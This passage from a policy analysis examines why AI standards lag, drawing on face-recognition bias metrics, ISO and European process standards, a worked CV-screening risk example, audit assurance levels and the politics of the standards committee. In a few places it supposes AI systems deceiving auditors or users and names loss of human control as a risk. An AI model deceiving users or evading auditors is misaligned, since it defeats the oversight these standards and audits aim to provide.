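| Spring 2023 | | Committee draft |
| October 2024 | | Standard published |

The committee responded to the dispute over formulas largely by no longer combining the two kinds of error. Vemury and Howard (2022), in *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates*, told a conference in November 2022 that the draft had deprecated the combined scores. The published standard (ISO, 2024) has two methods for comparing more than two groups. A tester can divide the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates (the *n*th root of the product of *n* rates) or calculate a Gini coefficient. Formulas for a combined score remain only in an informative annex, which contains no requirements. Other clauses cover how to define the groups, choose the threshold, decide how many people to test and state the uncertainty.

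NIST had meanwhile moved in the same direction. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, the agency's July 2022 report found no perfect summary measure but treated the worst error rate divided by the geometric mean as the leading candidate. A score of 1 means parity. Almost all algorithms scored between 1 and 2 for false non-matches, but scores for false matches ranged from just over 6 to more than 300. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a running table of results last updated in March 2025, gives this ratio and the Gini coefficient for each algorithm.

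The standard took four years and two months from the start of the project, compared with ISO's average of about three years. It was completed almost five years after NIST's 2019 study. Conditions were favourable, since NIST had been running vendor tests for nearly two decades before the study.

The case supports the main step in the science-first argument, because the choice of formula could reverse the verdict on an algorithm and only real data showed why. But it doesn't support a strict sequence in which researchers finish before a committee begins. SC 37 opened its project before anyone had published either rival formula. Howard and Yevgeniy Sirotin, two of the researchers who compared the formulas, also edited the standard. The US Department of Homeland Security paid for the research.

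Even the finished standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10, sets no limit on how large a demographic difference is tolerable. In 2019 Grother and colleagues wrote that nobody had ever formally specified such a limit for any biometric application. The standard is still a performance-testing standard rather than an outcome standard, despite five years of successful measurement science.

### Text retrieval and rescue robots

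Two other NIST programmes also began with shared tests. According to the 2019 plan, shared data from the Text Retrieval Conference revived research on information retrieval. A common test can therefore be worth building even if no committee standardises it.

NIST developed test methods and metrics that let buyers compare emergency-response robots, including ground and aerial vehicles. ASTM International was turning these methods and metrics into standards in 2019, and the organisers of a rescue-robot competition used versions of them to challenge researchers. NIST acknowledged that programmes like these are specific to their domains and that AI needs many more of them.

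### Deployment does not wait

While the committee worked, companies and governments went on using face recognition. It became a common way to unlock phones from 2015, about a quarter of American law enforcement agencies had access to it by 2016, and US border officials began using it at more than 200 locations from 2017. In the summer of 2020, the wrongful arrests of three Black men, all involving face recognition, came to light in the United States. SC 37 was opening its project at the time, and the standard was not published until 2024.

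Defenders of the science-first view can reply that a hasty standard would not have helped. Suppose a regulator had adopted the FDR in 2021 with equal weights and a pass mark of 0.9. More than 95% of the algorithms in NIST's data would have passed, even though a typical algorithm's false match rates differed between groups by a factor of 40 or 50. Police forces could then have cited the pass as evidence that their system was fair. Measurement may also have done some good before the standard existed, since Biometric Update reported in 2022 that bias had fallen as developers worked on it. It was hard to say how much bias had fallen, because there was no agreed measure.

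This is a good reply about the formula, but a standard on reporting could have come much sooner. In their 2019 study, Grother and colleagues listed what any report on demographic differences should contain, including the system's purpose, the type of error, the threshold, the groups affected and the consequences of a mistake. A committee could have turned that list into a short Technical Specification without settling which formula was best. The specification would not have prevented the arrests of 2020, but buyers would have known what to ask for afterwards.

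So it is better to judge separately whether each part of a subject is ready for a standard. NIST sometimes did this in 2024. For example, it thought that methods for recording metadata about the origins of digital content might be mature enough for a standard, but that watermarking and the detection of AI-generated content needed more study.

Another objection is that measurement depends on standards. Yoo (2026) points out in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* that the AI Act requires impact assessments, and doubts that anyone could carry one out without a standard to measure the system against. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made a similar point in a comment that NIST reprinted in 2019. A law may require a court's decision-making to be transparent, but without a standard that defines algorithmic transparency and how to measure it, nobody can easily tell whether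 a system complies. On this account, waiting for a mature measure is circular, because a measure matures partly through people agreeing to use it.

The history of ISO/IEC 19795-10 supports this to some extent, since the committee's work and the research informed each other. But the committee could see what was wrong with the early formulas only because NIST had the data. Without the data, its members would have had only opinions to rely on. The research therefore had to come before the final vote, but it didn't have to come before the first draft.

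Yoo also argues that some behaviour of complex systems appears only after people use them widely. If so, laboratory work beforehand cannot complete the science. Yoo cites IEEE's 2022 standard on automated driving as one that allows for this. It lists 23 attributes that an assessor can verify by inspection and, separately, six that only real-world use can demonstrate. Someone who wants measurement science to come first can accept this point, but must also accept that some measurements will come from systems already on the market.

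### When is the science good enough?

People who accept the argument still need to know when the research is sufficient. In 2024, NIST relied on judgement to decide this, although it and others were already working on a more rigorous method.

Without such a method, the science-first view sets no point at which research should give way to standards. Researchers can nearly always name another open question, and a company that wants to avoid a limit can keep asking for more research without openly opposing standards.

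It is hard to say even in hindsight when face recognition became ready for a standard. NIST had measured the differences by 2019, the committee had agreed terms by 2021, and researchers had compared the main formulas by 2022. The number of comments doesn't settle the question either. Experts submitted 47 on the first working draft, 68 on the second, 101 on the third and 93 on the fourth, even though Vemury and Howard saw the technical content steadily converging. Biometric Update's *Publication of ISO standard sets up biometric bias tests and measurement* reported that the final approval was unanimous. In January 2025, less than four months after publication, ISO marked the standard for revision, so the topic would still not count as ready if that required experts to have no more changes to make.

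However, the case suggests a workable rule. A topic could count as ready for a measurement standard once somebody has run the competing measures on the same data from many real systems and can explain why the results disagree. Outsiders could check whether a topic had reached that point, and a company could not postpone it simply by raising new questions. Demographic differences in face recognition would have met this test in 2022.

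One case is weak evidence for a general rule, and this was an easy case. Whether two photographs show the same person is a matter of fact. NIST had access to millions of government photographs labeled with identities, and developers submitted their algorithms voluntarily. The task also stayed the same while the algorithms improved, so data from 2019 was still useful in 2022. Sirotin thinks the standard could help people measure bias in other kinds of AI, which is plausible where a system sorts people and somebody can later establish the right answer.

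Harmful manipulation and loss of human control are much further from meeting the rule, because researchers would first have to agree on which events to count. Under the rule, standards for these risks clearly must wait, but there is no indication of how long. EU law already imposes duties concerning both risks, so developers need something to follow before the measurements exist.

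## The view that process standards should be used now

Advocates of process standards argue that a regulator who cannot yet measure whether an AI system is safe can still check whether its developer looked for dangers, tested for them, recorded the results and acted on them. NIST shares this view but also believes in measurement, so it values process frameworks most where metrics are missing. The two positions are compatible as long as nobody treats a well-run process as proof that the product is safe.

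### The case against fixed limits

*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025), by a law professor and a computer scientist, is the fullest recent defence of this view. Coglianese and Crum use "guardrails" to mean fixed rules about how firms must build AI systems or how well the systems must perform. They prefer management-based regulation, which requires a firm to manage its risks and keep people watching the system but gives it some freedom to decide how.

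People who favour using process standards now mainly cite the variety of AI. Anyone who writes a design rule or a uniform test has to assume a fairly stable class of products that fail in ways people understand. AI includes skin cancer detectors, film recommenders and general-purpose models whose uses nobody can list in advance, and many of these systems keep changing. Regulators also tend to know less about a system than its developer does. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on using race as a variable, which may fail to protect people because a model can still learn to discriminate from postcodes. The ban may also stop the developer from checking whether the model has done so.

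They concede in a footnote that performance tests remain reasonable for narrow tools. An AI-assisted braking system, for instance, should pass the same test as any other brakes. Their argument is therefore stronger for chatbots and agents than for a product that does one job, such as matching faces.

The leash approach also depends on human oversight, and one of its proponents' own cases shows how that can fail. In 2018 an autonomous car killed a woman who was crossing a street in Arizona at night. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never settled on how to classify her. The person whose job was to take over was allegedly watching television on her phone.

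### What the main documents require

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as ISO's older management standards for quality and information security. As *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) explains, it follows a plan-do-check-act cycle, in which a firm sets policies and assesses its risks, carries out its plans, checks the results and corrects what failed. An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives. If a system could seriously affect individuals or society, the firm must assess that impact separately. An accredited body can certify the firm, typically for three years, with annual audits in between.

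ISO/IEC 23894 gives advice on managing AI risks by adapting ISO 31000, a general guide to risk management. *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025) traces the problems the standard addresses to how AI systems learn from data, make decisions on their own and interact with the real world.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary too. It divides risk management into four functions: govern (assign responsibility and set policy), map (describe the system, its setting and the people it may affect), measure (test for the risks and track them) and manage (decide which risks to treat, and treat them). Organisations following the framework are expected to measure risks, but it doesn't include a scale for doing so.

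EN 18286 is stricter because it supports a law. The enquiry draft in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) defined quality as meeting regulatory requirements, whereas ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, also includes meeting customers' expectations. Under that draft, a provider must identify all legal requirements that apply to its systems and write a strategy for meeting them. The provider must also control design, data, suppliers and later changes, monitor systems after sale and report serious incidents.

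In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Leon Smith explains why Europe did not simply reuse ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the international standard did not fully match the final text of the AI Act. A harmonised standard also must not leave arbitrary decisions to the provider, such as which controls to pick from a list.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, like one for any process standard, covers the firm's procedures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the certificate does not attest that any system is safe, lawful or fair, and that the standard for certification bodies says the same.

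*CEDAR-42001* (2026) adds that conformity doesn't show whether a firm's practices are mature enough for the risks it runs. A company with a simple customer-service chatbot and one with a fleet of driverless lorries could hold the same certificate, although the second needs far more thorough procedures.

### A CV-screening tool under the European draft

prEN 18228 is the most product-focused of these documents. CEN based it on product-safety practice, and it covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, but not risks to the provider, such as lawsuits. The European Trade Union Confederation, which contributed to the draft, considers it particularly important for AI systems used at work, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*.

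Suppose a firm sells software that reads CVs and recommends whom an employer should interview, a use the AI Act treats as high-risk. The firm and its figures are invented, but the steps follow the order of the draft's clauses on analysis, control and monitoring.

#### Purpose, misuse and hazards

The provider first writes down the intended purpose, which is to rank applicants for office jobs while a recruiter makes every decision. It then considers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which can be deliberate or accidental. A busy recruiter might reject low-scoring applicants without reading their applications, or an employer might use the scores to decide who to make redundant.

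Next the provider looks for characteristics of the system that could cause harm. This tool learned from past hiring decisions. Coglianese and Crum recount that Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring algorithm trained in a similar way because it had learned from data dominated by male applicants and recommended men disproportionately. Suppose the CV tool has learned to mark people down for gaps in employment.

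That penalty is the hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation arises when a woman returning from parental leave applies to an employer that uses the tool. The harm is that she loses an interview for a reason connected with her sex. Under the draft's definitions, interference with a fundamental right counts as harm even if she suffers no loss and never finds out. She may also belong to a vulnerable group, which can include people who depend on a system's decisions for their livelihood.

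#### Estimating the risk

The draft defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. In a trial with equally qualified applicants, the tool recommends rejecting 30% of those with a career gap and 18% of those without, so the penalty adds 12 recommended rejections for every 100 applicants with a gap. Recruiters in the trial overrule a third of these recommendations. The draft's definition of probability includes the chance of avoiding the harm, so the penalty's probability of harm is 8 in 100.

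Severity is harder to assess, and the draft notes that it need not be expressed as a number. For harm to rights, the enquiry draft of EN 18286 listed considerations such as how many people are affected, whether the harm can be remedied and whether the victims include children. Being wrongly denied a job interview, for example, is less serious than losing a limb, but the applicant may never get another chance at that job.

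It is also not obvious how to combine the two. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) finds that multiplying them to get an expected harm is insufficient. It interprets "combination" as weighing the risk to rights against the system's purpose. On that reading, 8 in 100 is evidence for a judgement that the provider still has to make.

#### The provider's own limit

The provider now compares its estimate with its risk acceptability criteria. The clause on these criteria comes before the one on risk analysis, so a conscientious provider would set them before seeing any results. According to its scope, the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

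If the risk is too high, the provider has to reduce it. Product-safety practice is to change the design if possible, otherwise add a safeguard, and rely on warnings only for what remains. The provider first removes employment dates from the data that the model receives. This may not work, because the model may infer an employment gap from other details, much as it might infer race from a postcode. A second trial shows 6 extra rejections in 100. Recruiters again overrule a third of these, which leaves a residual risk of 4 in 100.

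Whether the tool is ready for sale depends on the limit that the provider chose:

| Provider's limit (extra rejections per 100) | Original tool: 8 | Redesigned tool: 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 5 | Too high | Acceptable |
| 2 | Too high | Too high |

A provider with a limit of 10 could sell the original tool unchanged, while one with a limit of 2 could not sell even the redesigned version, though both would have followed the same steps. This is odd given Smith's point about arbitrary decisions, because European rules stop a provider from choosing its controls at will but let it choose the level of risk those controls must achieve.

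The provider's freedom to set its criteria is limited. The criteria must be objective, and an informative annex covers the evidence for them. The draft defines acceptable risk by reference to "the current values of society" and notes that consulting affected people is useful when setting criteria. A provider would struggle to defend a limit of 50, but an assessor would have much less basis for challenging a choice between 2 and 10. Whether a private firm should make that choice at all is a political question.

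#### Overall risk and monitoring

A product can meet the limit for each individual risk and still be harmful. The tool may also undervalue foreign degrees and older applicants, and some older applicants have both a foreign degree and a career gap. The draft has separate criteria for the overall residual risk, which the provider evaluates after dealing with the individual risks.

Once the tool is on the market, the provider has to collect, review and act on information about it. A lack of complaints would not show that the tool was fair, because rejected applicants seldom know how the software scored them. The provider would need figures from employers on who applied and who got an interview, but employers may not have these figures or want to share them.

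### Whether following a process changes results

ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, sets no limit on pollution, much as ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on AI risk. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 facilities that American regulators class as major sources of air pollution. Facilities certified to ISO 14001 reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after adjusting for past emissions, compliance record, and the fact that facilities chose whether to join. A firm that already plans to clean up has more reason to seek a certificate, though, and statistical adjustments can't fully correct for this.

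The results for ISO 9001 are less encouraging about safety. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching adopters of the standard with similar firms that had not adopted it. Adopters were much more likely to stay in business, and their sales, employment and pay grew faster. Injury rates fell only slightly, and total injury costs did not fall. ISO 9001 aims at consistent quality rather than workplace safety, so we wouldn't expect a large effect on injuries. Still, the study suggests that a management standard can help a firm considerably without much reducing risks it wasn't designed to address.

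There is hardly any evidence of this kind for ISO/IEC 42001. *CORTEX* (2025) mentions two studies, one in logistics and one in clinical settings, that reported gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust. These are benefits to the certified firm, and neither study shows that the people affected by its systems suffered less harm. The standard was also so new that there had been little time to observe other effects.

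The ISO 14001 result should carry over to AI where the mechanism is the same. A firm that has to look for problems will find some and fix at least those that cost little to fix. But a factory manager can meter emissions to see whether the plan worked, while an AI developer without a valid measure of manipulation could faithfully complete the whole cycle and still check the wrong thing. The result therefore applies better to the CV tool, whose rejections anyone with the data can count, than to a general-purpose model that might deceive its users.

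Firms' motives for adopting the two standards also differ. The facilities in the ISO 14001 study joined a voluntary scheme. EN 18286 offers a presumption of conformity, which will also attract firms that want the legal protection while changing as little as possible. An assessor who checks the work properly could offset this, but firms that are content to do only the paperwork can usually produce it.

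Researchers could show that ISO 14001 worked only because somebody was already measuring pollution. Advocates of AI process standards recommend them where outcome measures are missing, so they cannot find out whether the standards work.

Researchers could measure the effect of a standard, at least for hiring tools. Lane recommends comparing a group affected by a standard with a similar group that is not, using measurements from before and after. Randomised trials are expensive, but studies of existing data can be quite cheap. The AI Act's December 2027 deadline leaves about a year to record how tools on the European market treat matched CVs. Researchers could repeat the test two years later and compare the change with that in tools sold only outside Europe. They would have trouble separating the effect of EN 18286 from that of the Act itself, unless enough providers chose to comply with the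 Act without using the standard.

### What an auditor could and could not verify

No one outside the firm has to check the CV tool's paperwork before it goes on sale. Smith notes that the Act lets providers of most high-risk systems assess their own systems and requires outside assessment mainly for biometric identification. An independent audit would be voluntary, and how much it added would depend on how thorough it was.

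Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels that indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. They designed the levels for companies that build the most capable models, so the durations and costs would be different for a small software firm:

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor would miss | Rough cost |
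|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to the system and some internal information | Dangers that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; deeper system access, internal records and staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
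| 3, high | Several years; full access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only the first level was achievable immediately. They expected the second to be achievable by mid-2026 and thought the top two might be possible during 2027 if companies and governments invested heavily.

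A management-system auditor of the CV tool would establish that the provider has a procedure for testing bias and has followed it. An auditor working at the first level could go further by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in a career gap, and would soon discover the tool's penalty for gaps. But that auditor would largely have to take the provider's word that employers use the version tested.

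At the second level, the auditor would repeat a sample of the provider's tests and confirm that the version under test matches the one on sale. The auditor would also read the records of decisions and might find, for instance, that the provider set its limit at 10 the day after the trial produced a figure of 8. An audit of the provider might not show whether recruiters read the low-scoring CVs, because the recruiters work for somebody else.

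Even an auditor at the fourth level could not say whether the provider's limit of 10 was too high. A higher level gives more confidence that the provider's claim to meet the limit is true, but the claim can be true even if the limit is easy to meet. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge companies against relevant standards as well as the companies' own policies, but under the relevant standard for the CV tool, the auditor would still be using the provider's limit.

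Their proposal still supports part of the case for process standards. They argue that testing one model in isolation can mislead, because a company runs many models and changes their settings after the test. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. An auditor therefore needs to know who can change the system, who approves a release and what happens after an incident, which are all matters of process. They would combine that knowledge with direct tests, and warn against audits becoming a "checkbox exercise".

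JTC 21 could make prEN 18228, which is still a draft, more useful without agreeing on a common limit. It could require each provider to publish its own limit beside the measured result. An employer choosing between three CV tools would then see limits of 2, 5 and 10 and could ask the third vendor why its limit is 10. The figures would be comparable only if every provider ran the same test, which is realistic to require for rejection rates but not yet for manipulation or loss of control.

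## The view that slow and narrow committees are the cause

One new clause in prEN 18228 would be enough to make providers publish their limits, but JTC 21 can add it only if its members broadly agree. Some critics think this committee process is the main reason AI standards lag. They say that consensus takes years, that most people who can afford to take part work for companies that prefer lenient rules, and that outsiders see too little of the work to correct it. If the critics are right, better measurements alone would change little, because the same committees would have to adopt them.

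The critics emphasise different faults. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory objects mainly to who writes the standards, while Adam Leon Smith puts more weight on how hard it is to reach agreement. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), David Manheim and colleagues argue that fixed standards are the wrong thing to produce, because standards for auditing AI go out of date quickly and a growing number of inconsistent ones does harm. They propose a standing board that would develop auditing methods and keep updating them. Such a board could revise a method without opening a new project each time, but it would still need people who know which methods work.

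### Who can afford to take part

Standards bodies don't pay the experts who write for them, and the experts typically cover their own travel and hotels. Large companies can easily afford this, but charities and university departments often can't. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standards, quotes someone from a non-profit who waited nine months for access to the documents. An official on one national committee said that about twenty people there really follow the work and at most five write the text.

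The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers. In reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the European Commission said the average yearly grants ranged from €366,000 for the trade unions to €1.65 million for Small Business Standards. The grants are for work on all standards, not only those for AI. The Commission says they cover most of the groups' costs, but none of the four has a vote.

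Critics also say that AI safety researchers rarely attend committee meetings. This is plausible, since none of the four funded organisations represents them, but there is little evidence for it. The best public count of JTC 21's members puts all academics and think tanks in one group, so it doesn't show how many are safety researchers.

Corporate Europe Observatory made that count by searching LinkedIn and other public pages for people who said they worked on JTC 21, or whom others described as members. It found 143:

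| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The group added the first two rows and concluded that corporate interests made up 55% of the members it identified. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees among the members.

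The Commission puts the number of experts at more than 200, so the list is incomplete. The corporate share may be somewhat too high, because consultants have more reason than civil servants to advertise committee work on LinkedIn. Corporate Europe Observatory, however, saw no reason to suspect bias in which experts had identified themselves.

The Commission, however, told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness sent to members in March 2025. It did not say how many people had answered, and the results are on a platform that requires a login. Two months before the questionnaire, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still in the majority.

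Much of the disagreement may be over how to classify the consultants. Some could reasonably call themselves independent, and without the 24 consultants the corporate share in the table falls from 55% to 38%. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped them with companies because they don't have to disclose their clients, and without that information nobody can tell which classification is right.

National delegations hold the votes in JTC 21, and votes matter more than headcounts. A multinational can join the standards body of every country where it has an office. One expert described people from seven countries raising their hands together to make much the same point. The expert later learned that they all had the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three delegations, although a head of delegation must present the national committee's agreed position. Only two of the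 British committee's 89 members came from civil society.

Organisations other than companies also have some influence. Small Business Standards leads the working group that drafts the European standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a difference in the working groups.

The four EU-funded organisations probably have less influence in SC 42, the international committee, because they have no automatic right to attend its meetings and joining would roughly double the resources they need. JTC 21 borrows heavily from SC 42 and other international committees. In late 2024, more than a third of its projects closely resembled existing ISO and IEC standards. Corporate Europe Observatory found a named editor for seven of the international documents, and six of those editors worked for companies.

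### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

The argument over quality management is the clearest example of the effect these numbers can have. According to an expert who sat on both JTC 21 and SC 42, large American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001 to meet the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard in SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management.

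Opponents objected to how ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk. In the standard, risk means risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights. The expert said this definition would have let a firm weigh people's rights against its own profit. The Commission eventually ruled the standard unsuitable for this part of the Act, and JTC 21 agreed to go through the standard line by line and keep what fitted. Corporate Europe Observatory estimates that the dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year.

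This is good evidence that companies tried to steer the committee, but they didn't get what they wanted. Much of the delay came from people resisting the companies, which complicates the complaint about slowness. A committee of only company experts would probably have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 quickly, and the Commission would then have had to reject it. Smith says the need for consensus in such a large and diverse committee was one cause of the delay. Adding more trade unionists, consumer groups and safety researchers might well improve the standards, but it probably wouldn't speed them up.

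### What outsiders can see

CEN and CENELEC do not release working documents outside the bodies that take part. Their code of conduct forbids participants from revealing the names or employers of others at a meeting without consent. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which aims to open up the process, has to refer readers to their national standards body for details of any draft. The Commission told the Ombudsman that even it held no record of the experts' employers, because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each person.

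The public can comment on a draft during the enquiry, but by then the committee has made most of the important choices. Standards bodies usually charge for copies of the finished standard. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission interprets the ruling as covering only standards that have been cited in the Official Journal, so drafts, minutes and lists of participants can remain closed to the public.

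Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, which must disclose their members and avoid conflicts of interest. The Commission replied in February 2026 that a conflict-of-interest rule would exclude the companies that build AI systems, and with them much of the expertise the committee needs. This is a fair objection to banning interested parties, but not a reason to keep their names secret. In a letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants.

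Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of each standard before approving it. She still encouraged it to use its available means to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. The Ombudsman's news release two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), led with that request.

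Both sides can find support in this outcome, but the Ombudsman investigates EU institutions, not private bodies such as CEN and CENELEC. Her finding clears the Commission of supervising the process badly, but it doesn't settle whether JTC 21 itself is balanced.

### How the AI Act's standards fell behind

The European standards are the best test of the case against committees, because they had a deadline and a law that depended on them.

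| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 |
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for the planned AI Act |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | Commission officials review all the drafts |
| During 2025 | The Commission replaces its request with one based on the final Act |
| August 2025 | The standards are due |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures |
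| January 2026 | The draft of EN 18286 fails its enquiry |
| May 2026 | Drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging enter enquiry |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones the high-risk rules; CEN and CENELEC publish EN 18286 |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286 and proposes to reform the system |

Some of the delay had little to do with the committee. The Commission made its first request before the EU adopted the Act, so JTC 21 began work on standards for a law that could still change. The Commission sent its amended request in the same year the standards were due.

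By February 2025 the Commission was worried enough to have about a dozen officials examine every draft. Their checklist included whether the tests in a standard are reproducible. The main problems they found concerned the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC set up the small drafting group for the six most delayed texts and decided that a draft with a positive enquiry could be published without a final vote. CEN-CENELEC explained that the committee would then deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. This could leave many comments unresolved at publication. The draft of EN 18286 failed its enquiry, so it didn't qualify. If it had narrowly passed, JTC 21 could have left all 1,288 comments on it for a later edition while firms were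 already relying on the first one for legal protection.

It is also doubtful that the final vote took the most time. EN 18286 took about 41 months from the Commission's first request to its citation. Roughly 29 of those months passed before the draft reached its enquiry, including the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001. The small drafting group therefore addresses the longer part of the process, but it leaves the writing to fewer people. CEN-CENELEC responds that the group consists of experts who were already active and that the working groups still see each draft before the enquiry.

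The emergency measures came too late to keep the Act on schedule. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring by 16 months and those for AI built into regulated products by a year. One sentence in the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives two reasons why complying with the Act had become a heavier burden than expected: the standards were late, and member states were late in setting up their authorities and conformity assessment systems. Finished standards might have weakened the case for a postponement but would not have removed it.

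### The Commission's proposed reform

On 6 October 2026 the European Commission proposed to replace the 2012 law on European standardisation. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the changes should cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. The Commission would set clearer deadlines and could make more use of technical specifications from outside the official bodies. Firms could also use interim documents to show that they comply until the full standard is ready.

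Other parts of the proposal address the complaint about narrowness. Standards bodies would have stronger duties to ensure that small firms, civil society, universities and public authorities can take part effectively, and would face new transparency requirements. Free online repositories would hold the standards that support EU law. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a group that follows technology policy, but the small-business association SMEunited warned in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that the reform could reduce small firms' role in standardisation to supporting EU legislation. The European Parliament and the Council still have to examine the text, so it is unlikely to help with the AI standards already under way.

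JTC 21 had about 27 months from the first request to the deadline, less than half the six years that the Commission says a standard takes on average. EN 18286 missed the AI Act's timetable but still took less time than standards usually do. Even at the pace the reform aims for, an average standard requested in May 2023 would arrive in May 2027, when the logging standard is now due.

The proposal also clarifies when the Commission may fall back on common specifications, technical rules that it adopts itself in place of a standard. The AI Act already allows these, but the Commission told the Ombudsman in February that it had no plans to use them at that stage. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Common specifications would avoid the need for consensus in JTC 21, but the officials writing them would need the same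 tests and evidence as the committee.

*For a standardisation governance act* (2024), from the European consumers' organisation BEUC, proposed letting the Commission specify that a standard be drafted only within the European bodies. This proposal came closer to addressing the cause of the ISO/IEC 42001 dispute. Under such a rule, JTC 21 might have spent less time arguing about whether to import a text written for another purpose. But it would also have had to write more from scratch, and companies that sell worldwide would have had to follow two sets of rules.

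### Slow procedure or missing science

JTC 21's first finished harmonised standard covers quality management. A lack of science would explain why this subject came first, because a process standard needs no new measurements, but the committ
ees' slowness would explain it equally well, because JTC 21 could reuse parts of an existing international standard.

The lateness of EN 18286 is more informative because nobody had to invent a test for it, yet the Commission could not cite it until about 14 months after the original set of standards was due. Engineers have also long known how to make software record what it does, but the logging draft entered enquiry three weeks after the cybersecurity draft, which covers a field where much of the science is still unsettled. If scientific difficulty had determined the order, logging would have been among the first to finish.

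Smith's comparison with cement supports the same conclusion. The revision of the European cement standard, EN 197-1, has taken more than a decade, although engineers already know how to test cement. He also describes delays to standards for medical devices, machinery and radio equipment. Nearly all radio equipment manufacturers had to plan for expensive outside assessments until the EU accepted a cybersecurity standard in 2025. These cases show that the system can stall even when the subject isn't AI, but not how much of the AI delay has the same cause. The Commission's six-year average is better evidence because it doesn't depend on picking the worst examples.

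But Smith doesn't blame procedure alone. He notes that parts of the AI Act go beyond anything in existing international standards, and that the regulator is asking for standards "in areas where there is no existing state of the art". More frequent committee meetings would not fill that gap. The reviewers' February 2025 complaint about technical detail may reflect the same problem, since drafters can't specify a reproducible test that nobody has developed. It may also reflect a preference for vague text. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many participants would rather have standards about best practice than enforceable requirements.

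The two explanations conflict less if lateness and content are treated as separate questions. Missing science need not delay a document, because the drafters can leave the difficult part to the provider. Under prEN 18228, for example, the provider decides how much risk is acceptable. If JTC 21 had finished that document on time, the CV-screening provider in the earlier example would still be choosing its own limit. Slow procedure therefore explains much of the delay in Europe, but not the lack of limits in the text.

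Company influence could explain some of that lack. The expert who sat on both committees said that requirements cost industry a lot of money, and that lobbying was why many international standards contained only recommendations. JTC 21's work gives this some support, since many of the same people are writing requirements there on subjects where SC 42 has only guidance. So existing knowledge would have allowed at least some of the international guidance to be stricter. But JTC 21 has not set limits, and outsiders can't easily tell whether companies opposed them, nobody proposed them, or members thought a horizontal standard was the wrong place for them.

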